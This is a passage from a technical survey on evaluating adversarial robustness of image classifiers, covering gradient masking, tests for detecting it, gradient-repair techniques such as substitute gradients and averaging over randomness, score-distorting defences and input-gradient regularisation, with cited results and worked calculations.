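With white-box access, the results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues attacked networks trained against FGSM, which is a weaker defense than training against PGD. On MNIST, smoothing raised the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 93% to 99% and reduced the average perturbation size from 3.03 to 2.39. On ImageNet, smoothing lowered that attack's success rate from 95% to 75% and PGD's from 100% to 69%. Plain PGD again found the smallest perturbations among the attacks that always succeeded, so an evaluator with gradient access had no reason to prefer a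 smooth attack on either dataset.

Smoothing didn't improve transfer in their tests either. Plain PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v3 succeeded on 12% of images against an adversarially trained one, while smoothed PGD perturbations succeeded on 1%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sharma and colleagues, because perturbations that follow the edges of a picture can still contain high frequencies.

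In their 2026 experiments, Duhme and colleagues trained some networks on perturbations with p chosen randomly between 1 and 2. On these networks, the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness generally moved to higher p, and attacks with p near 1 had to change a large share of the pixels. Adversarial training therefore seems to make concentrated perturbations particularly hard to find. The experiments don't show whether smooth perturbations are easier to find, because none of the attacks used a smoothness prior.

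None of these studies compares a smooth attack with an unrestricted one on a current adversarially trained model at the same ε and query limit, but an evaluator with white-box access can check whether the prior is likely to help. Computing the gradient takes two queries per image, and a cosine transform of the gradient then gives α² for every cutoff. If the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction holds much more than 1/64 of the squared gradient, a smooth black-box attack should save queries on that model. If it holds less, the restriction will waste queries, and a failed smooth attack would be especially weak evidence of robustness.

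## Testing whether a robustness gain is real

A defence is a change to a model, its training or its input processing, meant to make adversarial perturbations larger or harder to find. Robust accuracy can rise because the attack has become worse, as in the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, where neural networks looked hard to evade only because their gradients were close to zero. An evaluator therefore has to test the attack as well as the model.

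### How gradients mislead an attack

Some defences mask the gradient by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways they do this.

Gradients can vanish or explode in a long computation because the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of successive layers. A factor of 0.8 per layer leaves about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 100 layers, while a factor of 1.2 gives about 80 million. Defences that run an image through a network many times before classifying it often have this problem.

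Gradients can also shatter when part of the model's computation changes in jumps instead of gradually. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. The derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examine a network that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss at nearby points.

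A randomised defence, such as one that resizes the image by a different amount on every pass, has a different gradient on every pass. An attack that follows one of these gradients optimises against a version of the model that later passes won't use.

The loss can also be flat at the input and steep nearby. This needs no unusual component, because training alone can produce it, and a short calculation shows why it is deceptive. Let m be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label flips, and g the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient. Let C be a bound on the curvature, so that the slope along any straight line grows by at most C per unit of distance. After a distance r, the slope is at most g + Cr, and the loss has risen by at most gr + Cr²/2. The label can't flip until this reaches m. Solving gr + Cr²/2 = m gives

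guaranteed size = (−g + √(g² + 2Cm)) / C.

No perturbation shorter than this changes the label. If C is zero, the loss is linear and the guaranteed size is m/g, as in the linear case. Now suppose that m = 1 and a defence makes the gradient much smaller but the curvature much larger:

| | g | C | First-order estimate, m/g | Guaranteed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
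| After the defence | 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 0.10 |

The first-order estimate rises by a factor of 20, while the guaranteed size falls by about two thirds. With C at 200, the guaranteed size would be only 0.10 even if the gradient were zero. The guaranteed size is a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, and the two are equal only if the loss curves upwards at the maximum rate along the gradient. So the fall doesn't prove that the model has become weaker, but it shows that a small gradient isn't evidence of a stronger model.

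Masked gradients can be large. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found that on several masked networks it rose sharply right next to the image and then fell again. The gradient at the image was large, but an attack that took a long step along it overshot the peak and ended at a point that didn't help it.

### Tests in working order

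The easiest tests reuse attacks the evaluator already has. Gomes ran several of these tests on CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ unless a column lists another budget. Like NES, SPSA is a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from random changes.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD, ε = 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
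| Undefended | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on PGD, ε = 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping in training | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

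The first check is to run the attack with more steps and more restarts. If robust accuracy keeps falling, the attack hadn't finished, and the evaluator should continue until accuracy levels off. A many-step attack should also do at least as well as a single step. The network trained with FGSM had learned to resist one attack without becoming robust. The single step raised its accuracy from 71% to 77%, while 25 steps of PGD reduced it to zero.

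Even the undefended network has a gap of 43 points between one-step and many-step attacks, so a large gap mainly shows that one step is too few. Gomes suggests treating any large gap as a sign of masking, which would flag this network too. A small gap doesn't rule out masking either. On Adversarial Interpolation, PGD gained only 2.5 points over FGSM, but AutoAttack then gained another 34.5. If the gradient is misleading throughout the budget, extra steps and restarts follow the same bad directions.

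Sometimes a stronger attack does less damage for a reason other than masking. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in discrete pulses. Ten steps of PGD reduced its average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0.528 to 0.042, but 100 steps of APGD reduced it only to 0.056. This looks like masking, but their loss was the sum of the detector's confidence scores, and APGD lowered those much more, removing 89% of the detections compared with PGD's 29%. APGD was therefore the better attack by its own loss, though slightly worse by average precision. Tramèr and colleagues warn against such inconsistent losses, because even a perfect optimiser may not cause the intended error. The result comes from one detector, but it shows that a stronger attack doing less damage doesn't prove masking.

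The next test uses a very large budget. With no limit on ε, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so robust accuracy has to reach zero. Adversarial Interpolation kept 4%, so something was wrong with the attack. Feature Scatter passed this test, but moderate increases in the budget can be more informative. When ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the PGD-trained network fell from 29.5% to 8.0%, while Feature Scatter lost only 6 points. Such a flat robustness curve is suspicious, and Feature Scatter's 39.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smaller budget confirmed that PGD had missed many errors.

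Black-box and transfer attacks should never beat a white-box attack under the same budget, because a white-box attacker can run those attacks too. When one does, the white-box attack is probably relying on a bad gradient. In the original tests of thermometer encoding, perturbations transferred from another adversarially trained model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

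A failed black-box attack is much weaker evidence. SPSA left 41.0% accuracy on the network with clipped gradients, whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. On Feature Scatter, it did about as well as PGD, and both did far worse than AutoAttack. SPSA chooses its direction from the losses at points near the current image, so the same flat or irregular loss surface can mislead both SPSA and PGD. Athalye and colleagues also recommend trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. If any of these points causes an error when the gradient attack found none, the gradient attack is broken. Finding no error is only weak evidence of robustness, because a random perturbation usually has to be far larger than the smallest adversarial one to cause an error.

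Loss-surface plots can help explain a suspicious result. In the plots by Gomes, an undefended network's loss rises quickly along the gradient and stays high, while a robust network's loss rises slowly. A sharp peak followed by a drop suggests masking. But a plot covers at most a plane in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the loss can look smooth close to the image even if adversarial perturbations exist a little further away.

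### Planting an adversarial perturbation

All these tests compare one attack with another, and none of them has a known right answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, supply one by modifying the model so that an adversarial perturbation is certain to exist. For each test image, their method has four steps:

1. Sample many points well inside the perturbation budget and one or more points exactly on its edge.
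2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. Skip the image if no layer separates them perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer's outputs to the original range, then run the original attack on the modified model.

Every edge point is now an adversarial perturbation of size ε, so a failed attack has missed one that exists. The rest of the network is unchanged, so most of whatever might obstruct the gradient is still there. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also compare it with random sampling that uses about as many queries, because the test isn't informative if random sampling also succeeds.

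Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences against ℓ∞ perturbations. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed the test, and stronger attacks broke all 13. One of the 11 had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its attack found the planted perturbation on only 4% of images. The code let some of the network's running averages change during the attack. Freezing these averages and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 made the attack pass the test on every image and reduced the real model's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

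Some models include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues test this twice. In the regular version, they plant perturbations that the detector accepts. In the inverted version, they plant perturbations that the detector rejects, and they reverse its decision. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the regular version by luck, but is unlikely to pass both. For one such defence, the original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that also targeted the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

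Two flawed evaluations also passed the test. In one, the attack worked correctly, but the evaluation code gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so on some misclassified images the attack corrected the model's mistake. The test can't detect this bug because the modified model classifies every original image correctly, so the two labels are always the same. In the other, random sampling already succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

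An evaluator can usually make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the edge points, which leaves fewer successful perturbations. One defence had a robust accuracy of 32.3% under PGD, 8.2% under APGD and 0.7% under FAB. As the test became harder, PGD and APGD scored lower, while FAB still succeeded every time. But even a good attack will fail a test that is too hard. Four of the attacks that broke real defences failed the test, which may mean that even stronger attacks exist or that the planted perturbations were harder to find than the natural ones. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because the planted errors may not resemble the model's own.

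### Repairing the gradient

Once the evaluator knows what obstructs the gradient, the repair is often simple. For random defences it is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several draws of the random numbers:

∇E[L(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇Lᵢ(x)

where Lᵢ is the loss under the i-th draw. Suppose the average derivative for one pixel is 1, but the randomness adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw gives the correct sign 63% of the time. An average of 10 draws gives it 85% of the time, and an average of 100 nearly always. The price is computation. With 10 draws per step, each step of PGD needs ten times as many queries.

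For a step that isn't differentiable, Athalye and colleagues use a substitute gradient, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The forward pass runs the real model, and the backward pass replaces that step with a similar function that has a useful derivative. If a preprocessing step changes the image only slightly, the substitute can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

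Suppose a model rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and its margin then falls by 4 for each unit of brightness. At a pixel value of 0.52, the rounded value is 0.5 and the true derivative is zero. If the attack substitutes the identity for rounding in the backward pass, the derivative of the margin becomes −4, so the attack brightens the pixel. One step of 0.02 changes nothing, but a second brings the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and lowers the margin by 0.4. The substitute gradient is wrong at each point but matches the overall trend, so the attack usually needs more steps. The real function has to stay in the forward pass. Using the substitute in both passes made the attack many times less effective on thermometer encoding and completely ineffective on another defence.

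A third option is to remove the obstructing part during the search. If a model multiplies its logits by 20 and the loss gradient rounds to zero, the attacker can divide them by 20. If a defence first replaces each image with one from a restricted set, the attacker can restrict the search to images that this step leaves unchanged, so the gradient doesn't need to pass through it. Tramèr and colleagues recommend looking for the one or two parts that a complicated defence depends on. But they also advise including any preprocessing that has a usable gradient, because perturbations found without it may fail when it is applied.

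After any of these repairs, the evaluator has to check the final image on the complete, unmodified model. A poor substitute gradient can waste queries, but a perturbation that passes this check is a valid upper bound however the attacker found it. For random defences, one success could be luck, so Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten trials.

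### Two rounds of failed defences

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used these repairs on nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had come with claims of white-box robustness, and seven relied on masked gradients. The repaired attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. These are some of the results, at ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞ except for the last row, which uses a small ℓ2 budget:

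| Defence | Repair | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Substitute gradient | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Substitute gradient | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Averaging | 32.8% | 0% |
| Strongest image transformation | Both | over 60% | 0% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training, as in the second row, made the model less robust, because training had used a weak attack and the model had learned to resist only that one. Adversarial training alone, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack in the same study, 17 points more than with the encoding. The claims held up for the two defences that did not mask gradients, both of which were forms of adversarial training.

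Evaluators design an adaptive attack for the particular defence they are testing. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no researchers who proposed defences used such attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr's group then attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to the level of an undefended baseline.

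Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences. Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack made for an older defence, or added loss terms that made the attack harder to optimise. The successful attacks were consistently simpler, usually close to plain gradient descent on a better-chosen loss. No single attack would have broken all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation can't be automated.

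### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, an ordinary training choice, can also cause masking. Training normally pushes a classifier towards a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class to 1 − δ and divides δ equally among the others. With ten classes and δ = 0.75, the targets are 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each of the others, so the correct class's logit has to exceed the others by only about 1.1.

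Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, combined label smoothing with a low-compute form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. This training adds large random noise to each image and then takes one FGSM step. With all else equal, 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 0% without smoothing, but only to about 75% with smoothing (δ = 0.75). The effect mostly disappeared when they trained on ten-step attacks instead.

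They argue that smoothing flattens the loss close to the training images but leaves adversarial regions further out intact. This explanation is incomplete, because ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so a small gradient alone wouldn't stop it. The gradient directions must also be misleading.

They warn that this kind of masking may pass the 2018 tests. One example is Feature Scatter, which trains with heavy label smoothing, according to Naseer and colleagues. In Gomes's results, its accuracy fell to 0% with no limit on ε, and SPSA had no clear advantage over PGD, yet AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by 28.5 points more than PGD did. The 39% accuracy that remained under AutoAttack suggests that the defence may have real benefits too, though that figure is also only an upper bound.

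Naseer and colleagues repair the attack by guiding it with a second model whose gradients are not masked. The attack still runs on the target, but extra loss terms pull its output in the directions that cause errors in the second model. They report that this matches AutoAttack with much less computation.

### Black-box attacks can be misled too

An attack that never uses the gradient still depends on the scores it receives. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a defence that deliberately distorts those scores. It changes the probabilities that the service returns but not the classifier itself. The defence keeps the top class the same and alters the probabilities so that the margin appears to fall in directions that differ from the true ones. A step that lowers the margin from 0.60 to 0.55 might appear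 to raise it to 0.63, and Square Attack would then reject it.

The defence has a large effect on score-based attacks. These results are for a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 1,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, defended | Average queries, no defence | Average queries, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 30.7% | 112 | 11 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 4.2% | 466 | 21 |
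| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 28.1% | 186 | 99 |

The average number of queries falls because it counts only successes, which are now limited to the easiest images.

The defended service gives every image the same label as before, so every perturbation that fooled the classifier still fools it. The size of the smallest adversarial perturbation and the true robust accuracy at every ε are therefore unchanged. A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump also receives the same answers and needs exactly as many queries as it did without the defence. Because an attacker can always ignore the scores and use the labels, the defence can't raise the number of queries needed above what a label-only attack takes.

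The scores also remain partly informative. On ImageNet images, the gradient implied by the returned scores was often near 50° from the true gradient. A theorem by Javeri and colleagues implies that, at this angle, a random search with very small steps makes the wrong decision at least 28% of the time. That slows the search, but most decisions can still be right. In the linear model, a perturbation 50° away from the best direction has to be only 1.6 times as long as the minimum.

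Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet transformer, and these succeeded on 24% and 30% of images. The ordinary ℓ∞ Square Attack had succeeded on 34%, so if the adaptive attacks used the same norm, they did no better. One of them averaged ten responses per point, which helps against random noise. But the defence is deterministic, so repeated queries return the same distorted scores and use up the query budget. An attack designed around the distortion would be a much better test.

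The defence also makes the probabilities less useful to honest users. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, which is equivalent to moving 29% of the total probability from some classes to others. The defence also increases the time per prediction by about 15%.

### When a higher search cost is enough

Athalye and colleagues argue that the computation needed to find a perturbation shouldn't count as robustness. If the search takes one second on one model and ten on another, and both perturbations are equally small, they consider the models equally robust. This is the right standard for a white-box claim, because the attacker runs the search on their own hardware, can leave it running overnight, and may need to succeed only once.

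If the operator of a hosted service keeps the weights secret and controls how many queries users can make, raising the average number of queries an attack needs from 100 to 10,000 may make the attack unprofitable or give the operator time to notice thousands of nearly identical images. Salmani and colleagues' attacks, which are designed for queries that carry a price, apply to this setting.

The operator should then claim only that finding an adversarial perturbation takes more queries, and should measure how many with the most query-efficient attack available, including label-only and transfer attacks. The score-distorting defence should be compared with a service that returns only labels. Both defeat ordinary score-based attacks and leave the number of queries for a label-only attack unchanged, so the main advantage of distorting the scores is that users still get some. The protection also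 depends on secrecy. If the weights leak, or the attacker finds a good substitute model, the number of queries needed can suddenly drop to a handful.

### Putting a number on masking

A numerical measure that takes little compute could replace some of these tests, or at least show which models need them most. Gomes proposed several, including the average norm of the input gradient. Gomes expected this norm to be larger in masked networks because their loss has sharp peaks near the data. That fits the networks in the plots, but the curvature example has a very small gradient, so neither a large nor a small value is conclusive. Another measure is the cosine similarity between the gradient at the image and the perturbation that PGD finds. A low value means that the initial gradient is a poor guide to the perturbation. But PGD can also fail, in which case the gradient is being compared with the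 wrong direction.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, April 2026) combines two measures in a free testing tool that screens models before running compute-intensive attacks. The first measure compares how far apart different classes lie in the network's features, and takes about a thirtieth of the time of a PGD test. Talluri reports that its ranking of CIFAR-10 models agrees with AutoAttack's with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that about one pair of models in ten is ordered differently by the two rankings.

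The second, the first-order stationarity condition, measures how much more the loss could rise within the budget if its gradient stayed the same as at the attack's final point. A large value means that the attack stopped too early. A value of zero can mean either that the attack reached a maximum or that the gradient has vanished.

Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations his tool flagged for masking really had it. This figure doesn't account for masked models the tool missed, which an evaluator would wrongly trust. The results also come from one independent researcher testing his own tool. A measure that works across training settings would be valuable because masking isn't limited to unusual defences. According to Talluri, Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate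 and the weight given to robustness.

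## Training the model to be smooth in its input

Engineers can build a smoothness prior into a model by penalising large input gradients during training. In the linear example, the smallest adversarial perturbation is the margin divided by a norm of the weights. Near each image, a deep network's input gradient takes the place of those weights, so a smaller gradient can mean that an attacker needs a larger perturbation. It can also mean that the gradient is masked, so the reliability of a reported gain in robustness depends on the attacks used to measure it.

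### The penalty and its norm

Input-gradient regularisation adds a term to the training loss L:

L + (λ/2) ‖∇ₓL‖*²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖·‖* is the dual, in the sense of Hölder's inequality, of the norm that measures the attack. The dual norm is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks. If the loss is close to linear, the most that a perturbation of size ε can raise it is about ε‖∇ₓL‖*.

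Penalizing the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient can miss most of a model's vulnerability to an ℓ∞ attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A gradient concentrated in one of them has equal ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, while a gradient spread evenly over all of them has an ℓ1 norm about 55 times its ℓ2 norm. If the two gradients have the same ℓ2 norm, the penalty treats them alike, although an ℓ∞ attacker gains about 55 times as much from the second.

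Updating the weights requires the derivative of the whole objective with respect to each weight. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, so the update requires second derivatives, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to a weight. Drucker and LeCun computed these in 1991 by running backpropagation through the gradient calculation, a method they called double backpropagation. They aimed to improve accuracy on new data.

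Finlay and Oberman (2021), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replace the second derivative with a finite difference:

1. Compute the input gradient and divide it by its ℓ2 norm to get a direction d, which then stays fixed.
2. Move the image a distance h along d and compute the loss there.
3. Penalise the squared slope, ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)².

For ℓ∞ attacks, d is the sign of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of input values. This gives the squared ℓ1 norm up to a constant factor, which λ can absorb. Training a CIFAR-10 network this way took 5.2 hours, compared with 9.9 for double backpropagation.

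The finite difference also penalises curvature. In the earlier curvature example, a masking defence reduced the gradient g from 2 to 0.1 and raised the curvature C from 10 to 200. An exact penalty on g² would fall from 4 to 0.01, rewarding the defence. If the loss curves upwards at its maximum rate, the finite-difference slope is g + Ch/2. With h = 0.1, this slope rises from 2.5 to 10.1, and its square rises from about 6 to 102.

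### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss an attack can reach within the budget. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, replace the loss with its linear approximation around the image, which gives

highest loss within ε ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖*

For small ε, adversarial training amounts to adding a penalty on the unsquared norm of the loss's input gradient, with weight ε. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, the FGSM step is the perturbation that maximizes the first-order approximation of the loss.

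Finlay and Oberman obtain the squared norm by changing the attacker's constraint. Their attacker can use a perturbation of any size but pays a price of ‖δ‖²/(2τ) for it, where a larger τ makes size cheaper. If the slope of the loss grows by at most C per unit of distance, the attacker's best result, net of the price, is at most

L(x) + (τ/(2(1 − τC))) ‖∇ₓL‖*²

provided that τ is less than 1/C. This is the gradient penalty with λ = τ/(1 − τC), so a more curved loss calls for a larger λ, and beyond τ = 1/C the bound fails altogether.

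A penalty on the exact gradient also stops matching adversarial training once curvature can raise the loss as much as the gradient can. The gradient can add εg to the loss and the curvature up to Cε²/2, which are equal at ε = 2g/C. In the curvature example, the defence lowers this threshold from 0.4 to 0.001. At a budget of 0.1, the defended model's gradient alone gives a rise of 0.01 in the loss, but the gradient and curvature together allow a rise of up to 1.01. Full adversarial training searches for this larger rise, while the gradient penalty does not include the curvature term that causes it.

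One-step adversarial training has the same weakness, and the network that Gomes trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD. An exact gradient penalty could fail in the same way, because it limits only how much FGSM would increase the loss if the loss were linear in the input.

TRADES compares the model's output on the perturbed image with its output on the original image rather than with the label. The two outputs are identical when the perturbation is zero, so their divergence is at its minimum there and has no first-order term. The leading term grows with the square of the change in the output.

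### The first tests

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients* (2017). They penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the cross-entropy gradient on MNIST, photographs of house numbers and images of letters. They attacked the networks with FGSM at a range of ε, a repeated version aimed at a chosen class, and JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels one at a time. The penalised networks kept more of their accuracy than undefended ones, but these attacks are too weak to rule out gradient masking.

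A model can reduce a penalty on its cross-entropy gradient by becoming more confident, without becoming any harder to attack. Suppose there are two classes, the correct logit leads by 5, and the gradient of that lead has an ℓ1 norm of 50. The cross-entropy gradient then has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.33. Doubling both logits reduces this norm to 0.0045 and the squared penalty by a factor of more than 5,000, but the linear estimate of the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the prediction is 0.1 both before (5/50) and after (10/100).

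Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the logits' derivatives instead. The Jacobian J is the table of every logit's derivative with respect to every input value, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling the logits doubles this norm, so confidence no longer hides a steep model. They derive a first-order estimate of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation:

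estimated size ≥ (smallest lead of the correct logit) / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

They first trained each network normally and then continued training with the penalty, which gave slightly better accuracy than using it from the start. The table gives the average DeepFool perturbation as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm. The cross-Lipschitz penalty, from earlier work by Hein and Andriushchenko, acts on the differences between the logits' gradients. The adversarial training is the early kind that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

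| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial training | 22.4% | 1.2% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 23.4% | 1.4% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 29.0% | 2.1% |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.2% | 3.4% |
| Jacobian penalty with adversarial training | 36.3% | 6.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended network's. The Jacobian penalty also did best against FGSM on both datasets. It did best against JSMA on CIFAR-10, but did worse than the input-gradient penalty on MNIST.

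DeepFool is a poor test of this defence. The length of its first step is the lead divided by the gradient norm, and the penalty shrinks that norm, so on a curved model DeepFool could take longer steps and return a larger perturbation even if the boundary hadn't moved. FGSM takes only one step, and Jakubovitz and Giryes ran neither PGD nor an attack that avoids gradients. Their results show that three weak attacks became less effective, but not that the smallest perturbation grew.

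A smaller margin can cancel part of the penalty's effect. In their measurements on MNIST, the average Frobenius norm fell from 0.14 to 0.032, a factor of 4.4, but the DeepFool perturbation grew by a factor of only 1.7. If the first-order formula is roughly right, the margins between the top logit and the others must have shrunk by a factor of about 2.7.

### A stronger test of the gradient penalty

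Finlay and Oberman used a broader set of attacks on 1,000 images per dataset: PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, the label-only Boundary Attack, and LogBarrier, which searches along the decision boundary. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results in ℓ∞, as accuracy in per cent:

| Training | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Training time |
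|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 h |
| Seven-step adversarial training, ε = 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 h |
| Seven-step adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 h |
| "Free" adversarial training, m = 2 | 93.2 | 77.4 | 36.1 | 1.9 h |
| Gradient penalty, exact | 87.4 | 66.1 | 19.6 | 9.9 h |
| Gradient penalty, finite difference | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 h |

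"Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and it repeats each batch m times.

Finlay and Oberman describe the penalty as competitive with adversarial training while taking less than half the training time. That description is fair at ε = 2/255, where the best adversarially trained model leads by 1.7 points, but at 8/255 the lead grows to 12.7 points. The widening gap fits the first-order argument, under which the two methods are equivalent only at small ε.

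The penalty did better in ℓ2, where the smallest perturbation found had an average size of 0.81 for the penalised model, 0.74 for an adversarially trained one and 0.12 for an undefended one. But the adversarial training had used ℓ∞ perturbations, so this comparison favours the penalty. The penalised model was also less accurate on clean images, at 79.7% compared with 83.7%.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with the penalty in 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without it. They used a lenient measure of accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if the true label was among the top five. Accuracy rose from 9.8% to 47.2% at 2/255, but reached only 4.1% at 8/255. They used an ℓ2 penalty here, which is the wrong one for ℓ∞ attacks.

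Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of h. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was 30.1% with h = 0.01, 41.3% with h = 0.1 and 16.1% with h = 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 changes each pixel by about half a brightness level, so the best setting measured the loss only a short distance from the image. Finlay and Oberman think the finite difference works better than the exact penalty because it also controls how far the loss departs from its linear approximation. This matters especially for networks made of linear pieces, where the gradient at an image gives no information about the neighbouring piece.

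### Whether the gain is masking

Finlay and Oberman argue that the penalty doesn't mask the gradient. They measured the average gradient norm of the model's margin and a quantity ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss rises above its linear approximation within ε. These are their estimates for ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Average gradient norm | ω(0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.05 | 1.80 |
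| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Gradient penalty, exact | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Gradient penalty, finite difference | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The finite-difference model has a small gradient and a small ω, both almost the same as after adversarial training. A model that masks its gradient through curvature would have a small gradient but a large ω. The exact penalty barely changed the gradient or ω, possibly because it made the model more confident instead of smoother.

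The attack results support the same conclusion. PGD found the smallest perturbation on most images, as expected with a usable gradient, although another attack did better on a significant share. Finlay and Oberman also applied a certification method that averages predictions over noisy copies of an image. At an ℓ2 size of 0.5, it guaranteed 37% accuracy for a penalised model and 8% for an undefended one, but this guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier.

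These results make it unlikely that masking explains most of the gain. But the 41.3% is still an upper bound. The tests included neither AutoAttack nor an attack designed for this defence, and ω comes from sampled perturbations, which can miss the worst direction.

The sampling matters more for the per-image bounds. Let m be the margin and g the dual norm of its gradient. No perturbation of size up to ε can change the label if

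(m − ω(ε)) / g ≥ ε.

With the penalised model's averages from the table, an image whose correct class leads by 0.3 in probability gives (0.3 − 0.02)/0.35 = 0.8, so it passes at ε = 0.5. No image passes on the undefended model, because ω(0.5) is 1.80 and a lead in probability cannot exceed 1. Once ω is known, the test takes only two queries per image.

This would be a proof if ω were exact, but Finlay and Oberman estimate it by fitting a distribution to the largest values they sample, and they call the result a heuristic. For the penalised model at 8/255, the bound on the error rate is 55.3%, but their own attacks reached 58.7%. The attacks exceed the bound in six of the 16 comparisons on defended CIFAR-10 models. The largest gap is for an exact penalty with λ = 0.1, where the bound at 2/255 is 25.7% and the attacks reached 41.6%. An evaluator can use these numbers to compare models but not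 to guarantee anything about an individual image.

### Penalising curvature and non-linearity

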